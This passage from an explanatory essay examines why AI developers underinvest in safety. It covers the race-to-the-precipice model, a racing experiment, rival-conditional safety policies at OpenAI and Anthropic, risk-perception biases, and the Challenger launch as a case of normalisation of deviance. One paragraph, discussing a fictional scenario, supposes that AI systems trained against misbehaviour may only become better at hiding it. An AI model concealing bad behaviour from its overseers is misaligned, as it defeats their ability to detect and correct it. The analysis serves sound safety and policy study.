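The experts also thought, on average, that competition between developers or states had about a 17% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and that failures of governance had about a 14% chance. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the figure for competition fell to 7%. The governance category covers the oversight of AI in general, so it does not measure how often management fails inside developers. But Saeri and colleagues argue that competition and failures of governance are connected, because developers under competitive pressure are tempted to lobby for weaker regulation or to offer self-regulation instead.

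These percentages are opinions, and there are reasons to think they are too high. Respondents were chosen for their knowledge of AI risk rather than for forecasting accurately, and people who agree to answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. "Catastrophe" also included any financial loss above $100 billion, a hundredth of the harm in the example above.

### A model of the race

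The $1 trillion example leaves out competition, which can further discourage care because a developer that takes its time over safety may lose its place to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so each increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

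A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum µ is large, capability matters more compared with risk-taking, because the teams are usually far apart and cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The simplest case is one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so the cut brings a gain of εse/µ. The cut also adds a risk of ε if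 the team wins, which costs ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = µ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety and the chance is zero.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. With a lead of Δ over the runner-up, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. If it chose more than Δ/e, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

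The table shows the chance of disaster from these formulas when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity raises the risk here. More teams also raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster then falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among more teams is rarely weak.

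Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing about teams' capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows nothing about capabilities chooses one level of safety for all situations. A team that does know may take more risk because it learns that it is weak and needs to gamble, or that it is leading but its closest rival is right behind it. However, keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

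### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends most on the assumptions that precautions slow a team down and that the first to finish wins everything. In practice, several developers sell similar products, and one that releases three months late loses some revenue but not the whole market. In the model's terms, close rivals therefore have two opposite effects on safety. They leave the leader with a small Δ, which reduces safety, but they also make losing less bad, which lowers e.

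How much teams cut safety depends heavily on e. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities and a µ of 2, no team cuts safety unless e is above 0.4. Since e measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster, it depends on whose losses count. For a firm's owners it could be close to 1, because the most they can lose is the value of the firm, and either a rival's success or their own disaster could wipe that out. It should be much lower for anyone who expects to die in the disaster, unless they think a rival's success would be nearly as bad.

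Some people in the industry may think that. Häggström notes that OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of DeepMind, now part of Google, and that distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. Hostility between countries could have the same effect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China to build human-level AI first could become a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They also write that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American policy of trying to beat China could help turn it into a rival.

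Other assumptions matter less for the direction of the result. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real developer in fifth place can also have an accident, so the model probably understates the danger of adding teams. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds. If they underestimated it, they would presumably cut more.

### An experiment with paired players

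There is little direct evidence on whether people behave this way in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with 471 volunteers from an online recruitment platform. Their main analysis covers 338 of them.

Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

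A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group, of a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

The rules make a small amount of risk very tempting. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, faces a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. But a player who chooses Unsafe in every round against a Safe opponent can expect only about 12 units.

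From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Before collecting any data, they had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

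Their main findings are more tentative because they come from looking for other patterns afterwards. The clearest is that players tended to match their opponent's previous choice. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the round before.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is therefore too strong, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the results as cause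 and effect.

Every participant had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the $1 trillion example, most of the harm falls on outsiders, which ought to make people less careful than the participants were, though some might be more careful if they knew they could hurt others. Playing for a few pounds is also very different from deciding a company's future. The experiment is probably most useful as evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, and some developers' written policies allow them to do the same.

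### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's published rules on dangerous capabilities have included a clause about rivals. Under these rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But in the accompanying post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

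The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the clause's conditions in full. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

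OpenAI's framework covers this under "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that one more system adds to the existing risk. The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by withholding a similar one. The reasoning is much less convincing for accidents. A rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own systems less likely to escape their controls, so the two risks add up. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, when it would have a commercial reason to find that it had.

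If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken their requirements. The promise to remain more protective would limit the damage, but safeguards slightly better than a very careless rival's might still be far from adequate.

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped committing unilaterally to some of its strictest safeguards because of a similar worry about rivals. Its earlier policy, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The company now calls the situation a collective action problem, and one of its objections to pausing alone is that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*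 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

GovAI reports a second justification that has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Any strict rule that a company applies to itself has this weakness, because the company decides whether it needs the safeguards it would have to pay for.

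People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have read the old policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic on LessWrong replied that the old text clearly read as unconditional, and that making the policy conditional was a massive change.

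The critic seems right about the substance. Under the old policy, the company could go ahead without the promised safeguards only if it first rewrote the policy in public and explained why. Now it can fall short of its recommendations for the industry without changing the policy.

Anthropic did add commitments that work in the opposite direction. In effect, the company promises in its policy to be more careful when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations.

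Fernández Domingos and Han offer a way to think about when promises like this can hold. Alongside their experiment, they analysed four simple strategies for the same game. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only stable strategy was to begin with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. When it was 10% or 60%, the stable strategies were to choose Unsafe every time, or to begin with Unsafe and then copy. Conditional care was thus stable only when risk-takers were likely to suffer heavy losses themselves, which they would not be in the $1 trillion example. Players of this game also see each other's moves after every round, whereas a developer has to find out whether its rivals are really taking the precautions they claim.

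### When care pays

A developer can also gain from precautions, which the argument so far treats only as a cost. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the race model, objected that teams need their systems to be safe in at least some respects for the systems to work in the real world. A business will not pay for an AI agent that deletes its files. Competition encourages care in such cases because dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival, but only for faults that customers notice and that hurt them. An agent that works perfectly for its customer but makes it easier to attack a third party's computers may still sell well.

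Reputation can make even a small accident expensive. If an accident causes $50 million of damage but frightens away customers worth $2 billion to the firm, the firm has more reason to prevent it than society does. Concern for reputation encourages care most when accidents are frequent and visible, because the public can then learn which developers are careful. It is a weak safeguard against disasters so rare that a careless firm will probably look as safe as a careful one for many years. A firm that fears for its reputation also has a reason to hide its accidents, so the public needs some way to find out about them.

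Liability is the most direct remedy for an externality, since it makes the firm pay for harm to outsiders. A firm worth $1 trillion that might cause $100 billion of harm could pay in full, and would have about the right incentive to take care if victims could always prove their case. If victims won only one time in five, the firm's expected payments would be a fifth of the expected harm. If the harm were $10 trillion, the firm could pay at most a tenth of it, even if victims always won. A small developer would run out of money at much lower levels of harm, since a firm worth $1 billion could pay only 1% of a $100 billion loss.

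Liability could still indirectly encourage care against catastrophes if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent extreme ones. Good security, for example, protects customers' data as well as a model's weights. But checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon does much less to prevent everyday accidents, so a firm that worries only about ordinary lawsuits would have little reason to pay for it.

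Employees can see precautions that customers and courts cannot. A developer that depends on a small number of skilled researchers may have to convince them that it is being careful, or risk losing them to a competitor. This gives the researchers influence only if enough of them care about safety, know what is happening in other parts of the company, and are in a position to leave or speak out. The most cautious researchers may also leave the least careful developer, and those who remain will then put less pressure on it.

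Saeri and colleagues recognise some of these forces. They say the experts see developers as moderately to highly vulnerable because developers can face lawsuits, damage to their reputation and action by regulators. But they observe that other safety-critical industries combine liability with mandatory standards, enforcement and a public expectation of low risk, and that the equivalents for AI are new or missing. Private incentives for care are therefore probably strongest for large, well-known developers and for ordinary accidents, and weakest for a small developer whose system could do far more damage than the company is worth.

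## Why people underestimate what their decisions can do

The calculations about competition and cost were based on the assumption that a developer knows how much risk it is taking. A developer that underestimates the risk will take too little care even if it would bear all the harm itself. Psychologists and risk analysts have found several ways sensible people come to underestimate risk. Many of the experiments used students or imaginary situations, so how well the results apply to people who build AI is a matter of judgement.

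### Rare events that have not happened yet

People learn about some risks from a written description and about others from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives vaccination as an example. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. A doctor knows the same figure, but also remembers many vaccinated children who were fine.

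To test whether this matters, Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of options for small amounts of real money. Half read what each option paid and how likely each payment was. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked to see what came up before choosing one to play for money.

One of the six problems resembles a decision about precautions. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from pressing the buttons. In all six problems, the students who learned from experience chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to those who read the odds. The gap between the groups averaged 36 percentage points, though in one problem it was small enough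 to be due to chance.

Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would suggest. In the problem about losses, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than expected, and all 12 gambled. Only six of the other 13 did. Students also gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen last, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

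Researchers disagree about whether small samples are the whole explanation. If they are, the students correctly weighed what they had seen but hadn't seen enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this view to Fox and Hadar and argue against it. Sharing accident records among AI developers would largely solve a problem of small samples, but it would do less for developers who give too little weight to rare events they already know about.

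The students who read the odds seem to have made the opposite mistake. People who choose from a description usually give small probabilities too much weight, so a developer that relied only on written risk assessments might be too cautious. But developers also have their own experience, which can quickly outweigh what they read. When players know the odds and also see the result of every round, they tend at first to choose a certain loss of 1 over a 5% chance of losing 20. In fewer than five rounds, they come to prefer the gamble.

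### What a clean record can show

Suppose each release of a new model carries a 1% chance of a serious accident and a team makes 20 releases. The chance that the team never has an accident is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If many teams did this, the accident rate averaged across all of them would be about 1%, but about 82% of teams would have a record that looked perfectly safe. The rest would have had at least one accident in 20 releases, so they would tend to overestimate the risk.

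A team with a clean record might ask how high its risk could still be. One common method is to find the risk p at which a record this good would happen only 5% of the time. For 20 releases, that means solving

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 14%. For longer records, the answer is close to three divided by the number of releases.

| Releases without an accident | Chance of such a record if the true risk is 1% | Highest risk the record leaves plausible |
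|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 50 | 61% | 6% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |

By this method, a team would need about 30,000 clean releases to show that its risk was below one in ten thousand. No developer will ever have such a record for its most capable models, so evidence that the risk is very low has to come from somewhere else.

A clean record is still some evidence of safety. If a team starts out thinking that its risk of an accident per release is equally likely to be 1% or zero, 20 clean releases should lower its confidence in the 1% figure from 50% to about 45%. Most people would probably expect years of work without an accident to lower it much more.

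Other teams' records help because they make the sample larger. If ten teams each make 20 releases at a 1% risk, there is about an 87% chance that at least one team has an accident. But about eight of the ten would have had no accident of their own to warn them. To learn from an accident elsewhere, those eight would have to believe that it could have happened to them, and it would be easy to decide instead that the other team was careless.

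In all these calculations, the risk stays the same from one release to the next. But AI models become more capable, so 20 safe releases of weaker models may be poor evidence that the next one will be safe. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay imagining how a disaster might happen, describes a worse case in which developers train their systems to stop behaving badly and the number of known incidents falls sharply. One character takes a chart of the decline as proof that a large enough model would essentially never cause an incident. Another replies that the systems may only have become better at not getting caught.

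The story is fiction, so it doesn't show that this will happen. But if a more capable system is also better at hiding bad behaviour, the lack of known incidents becomes weaker evidence of safety as the stakes rise. The arithmetic in the table would then be too optimistic, because it assumes the team notices every accident.

### Near misses that people read as successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A team that has had one knows more about its risk than a team with an uneventful record. For example, if there is about one accident for every ten near misses, a team that has had three near misses in 20 releases should estimate its risk of an accident at about 1.5% per release, even if it has never had one.

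People often judge a near miss as if it were a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a success and a near miss, but significantly different ratings after a failure.

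In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose a riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

This response can be reasonable, because surviving a danger is evidence, though weak, that the danger is small, as with the 20 clean releases. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their results suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. Someone could therefore give the correct probability in a risk report and still decide as though it were lower.

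Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes studies of flood and hurricane risks in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action after a near miss. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports that 142 pilots who read fictional accounts of other pilots taking off in doubtful weather treated close calls much like flights that had gone well.

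But some near misses frighten people into taking more care. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, describe people making riskier decisions when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The same event can also be described as a disaster that almost occurred, which is much less comforting. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, an article for disaster planners, writes that a close call may or may not make people more likely to evacuate the next time. She cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996 that found no complacency in South Carolina after the first storm missed the state.

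Management can influence how staff interpret a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports on Peter Madsen's study of problems during two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor, and more likely when it put safety above other goals. An AI developer that rewards staff for shipping on time may therefore record few near misses when it most needs to know about them. If a shortcut leads to a near miss but no harm, it may also become normal practice, which sociologists call normalisation of deviance.

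### When the harm is a thousand times larger

A decision-maker also has to judge how much harm an accident could do, but people's concern grows much more slowly than the harm. Psychologists call this scope neglect. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

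In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied such studies to global catastrophes. He argued that emotions don't grow in proportion to the number of people at risk, so a threat to billions of people may feel hardly worse than a threat to thousands. He also cited a survey about chlorinated drinking water, in which people offered only about four times as much money to remove a risk 600 times larger.

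Suppose a developer would spend $1 million to avoid a small chance of killing a thousand people. It should then be willing to spend about $1 billion to avoid the same chance of killing a million. But if its concern grew only as fast as in the drinking-water survey, it would spend less than $5 million.

Surveys about birds and water differ greatly from a company's release decisions. Respondents may give an amount that feels like a suitable donation without trying to value each bird, whereas a company can hire analysts to do the multiplication. Each group in the bird study saw only one number, and people who saw all three side by side might well have given more sensible answers. A developer could correct for this at little expense by comparing the worst plausible outcome of a release with smaller accidents that it already spends money to prevent.

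### When the reasoning itself is wrong

Nobody can learn the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe from experience, so analysts have to calculate it from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result is only the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

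P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds almost exactly one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100, or ten in a million. The reader should therefore put the risk at about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the chance that the report is wrong.

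The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.

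A longer argument has more steps that could contain an error. One study put the chance that a particle collider in the United States would produce a substance that would consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the study reported.

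The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, but anyone who observes this must be living on a planet that survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. After correcting for it, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The risk can be low even when the argument for safety is flawed, which is why the formula includes the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

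That chance is the hardest number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know it. Their method is better at showing that a tiny figure is untrustworthy than at supplying the correct one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from a talk on the later Large Hadron Collider, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance of disaster below one in 10^40. The danger may well be negligible, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a figure that small.

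### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues divide errors into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or someone may miscalculate. Their main example of a faulty model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15.

The bomb contained two forms of lithium. Its designers expected lithium-6 to fuel the explosion and left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. The lithium-7 also reacted, and it contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

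The designers understood the relevant physics and knew that the stakes were high. Checking their arithmetic again would not have helped, because the error was in what they had left out. An AI developer could similarly test a model carefully for every danger on its list, and the model could still do harm in a way that wasn't on the list.

Castle Bravo is only one case, and people remember it because the prediction failed. It shows that capable experts can make such an error in a very serious experiment, but not how often they do. The designers had also predicted the size of the explosion, rather than claiming that a disaster had a tiny probability.

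### Does this prove too much?

Ord and colleagues argue that an activity can count as safe even though any argument for its safety might be wrong. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say there is no plausible way for it to do so. They add that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system if researchers can describe plausible ways for it to do great harm.

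Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a million almost always raises the estimate, because the estimate can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection, that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk, is right for middling probabilities, where doubt can lower the estimate as well as raise it.

For the same reason, the correction matters much less when the stated risk is already large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that compares AI with the *Challenger* disaster, observes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Under the reader's assumptions in the example above, an estimate that AI in general has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe would stay at almost exactly 10%.

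It is more useful for judging a single release, because a developer is more likely to claim that the risk from one model is very low. Arguments about AI are also probably less reliable than arguments in physics. Suppose a developer puts the chance of serious harm from a release at 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is badly flawed, and a 5% chance of serious harm if it is, the overall chance of serious harm is about 0.6%, six times the developer's estimate.

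A second, independent argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Physicists used this approach to assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. They also argued that, if the black holes did not evaporate, physics as they understood it ruled out the combination of properties that could make them a danger only on Earth. Finally, they argued that any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

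AI developers may find it harder to make their arguments independent. Ten tests of a model's abilities are not ten independent arguments if they all depend on the model showing everything it can do.

### Forecasts of AI progress

A developer chooses its tests and security partly based on how capable it expects the next model to be. If the model turns out stronger than expected, those precautions may be too weak, even if the team carries them out perfectly.

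There is some evidence that experts underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In late 2025 it asked what score the best AI model would get on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. In 2025 it had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier tests.

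The jump on the programming problems was smaller than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, and none more than one. Each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points.

Not all forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. Epoch AI describes these forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Expecting fast progress may have made them more accurate, but it could also lead them to overestimate progress if it slows.

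In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported its panel's newer forecasts of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but gave only even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Both steps are about the same proportional increase, so the experts' forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028. The experts could be right, but a developer that planned its precautions around their forecast would be relying on that slowdown.

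### Leaders who state the risk openly

Failure to see the danger doesn't easily explain why the heads of AI companies go ahead. As Häggström noted, Altman and Amodei have both spoken openly of catastrophe. They also seem less likely than other experts to underestimate AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI laboratory leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

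Ignorance of the risk cannot be the only reason developers take too little care. A leader who knows the risk may still accept it because of competition, or because most of the harm would fall on other people. Such a leader might even exaggerate how powerful the technology will be because investors like to hear it. Public statements are therefore imperfect evidence of what anyone believes.

People can also believe that AI is very dangerous in general while underestimating the danger of their own next release. Altman and Amodei have warned about the whole future of the technology, but a release decision concerns one model, which probably resembles earlier models that caused no disaster. Dillon and Tinsley's participants felt safer after near misses without necessarily changing their estimate of the odds, and an executive might do the same. However, no experiment has tested this on the heads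 of AI companies, who would behave in much the same way if they understood the risk of each release and chose to accept it.

The leaders' statements are also little evidence about the many other people whose mistakes could cause an accident. An engineer who connects a test environment to the internet is probably not thinking about the chance of human extinction. The engineer knows that the same setup has worked many times before, and is in a similar position to the students in Haifa who pressed a button seven times and never saw the large loss.

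## Why safeguards weaken over time

A developer can start with good safeguards and gradually lose them without anyone deciding to take more risk. So the care it took when it adopted a rule is weak evidence of how careful it is a few years later.

### How a shortcut becomes the rule

A precaution takes effort every day, and its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Suppose a team requires a second engineer to spend an hour checking the network settings before each test of a new model. Skipping the check causes an accident once in 1,000 tests, and an accident loses the company the equivalent of 10,000 hours of work. Each skipped check saves one hour but loses ten on average, so the team should keep checking.

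The team is unlikely to learn this from experience. One evening, after the second engineer has gone home, the first runs an urgent test alone. Nothing goes wrong, as is the case 999 times out of 1,000, and skipping the next check feels less risky. After 100 skipped checks, the team has saved 100 hours and has about a 90% chance of having had no accident.

By then, new staff are learning the job from people who don't do the check, and managers are planning schedules around the shorter test. Eventually somebody edits the written procedure to match what everyone does. Anyone who wants to bring the check back has to argue for what now looks like extra work, and can't point to an accident it would have prevented. The next shortcut starts from the new procedure, so a series of small changes can leave a team far below a standard it would never have dropped all at once.

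### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, failed.

Engineers found a damaged O-ring after the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says they added a heat-resistant putty as a further sealant. The shuttle kept returning, so their repeated fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

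On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three locations discussed the forecast of 22°F (−5.5°C) by telephone, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, but they didn't have enough data to convince the managers. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how faith in the backup O-ring helped turn a firm limit of 53°F into a vague warning that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". But cold stiffened both rings, so the conditions that made the main ring more likely to fail also made the backup less reliable.

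Vaughan spent ten years researching *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which concludes that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. The managers had mostly followed NASA's own procedures, under which they had formally accepted the seal damage before successive flights. This contradicts the official commission and the press, which largely blamed managers for knowingly overruling the engineers to keep to the schedule.

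The two accounts suggest different remedies. The threat of punishment may deter a manager who knows that a risk is too high, but it does little to sway one who thinks the risk is normal. An outsider who has not spent five years seeing the same damage recur without causing harm is more likely to object. Schedule pressure still matters in Vaughan's account, because it influenced what people at NASA came to regard as normal.

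A single disaster can't show how often this happens, and researchers seldom make long studies of organisations whose shortcuts never led to one. But NASA did repeat the pattern. In 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* after a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

### Drift towards the boundary

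Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers a more general model of where the pressure comes from. He describes an organisation's daily work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. If the work crosses the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, staff have more work than they can bear; and if it crosses the third, the work is no longer safe.

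Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff avoid overwork by finding easier ways to work. Both tend to push the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, so they keep coming across cheaper and easier methods. A firm's accounts show how close it is to bankruptcy, and staff know when they are exhausted, but usually nobody can see how close the work is to an accident.

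One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Rasmussen describes how people working separately on the ship's design, cargo, passengers, schedule and move to a port with a different berth all contributed to the disaster. They were all trying to save time or money in their own area, and none could see how far the others had already reduced the margin of safety. He argues that if an extra precaution had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would very likely have caused an accident later.

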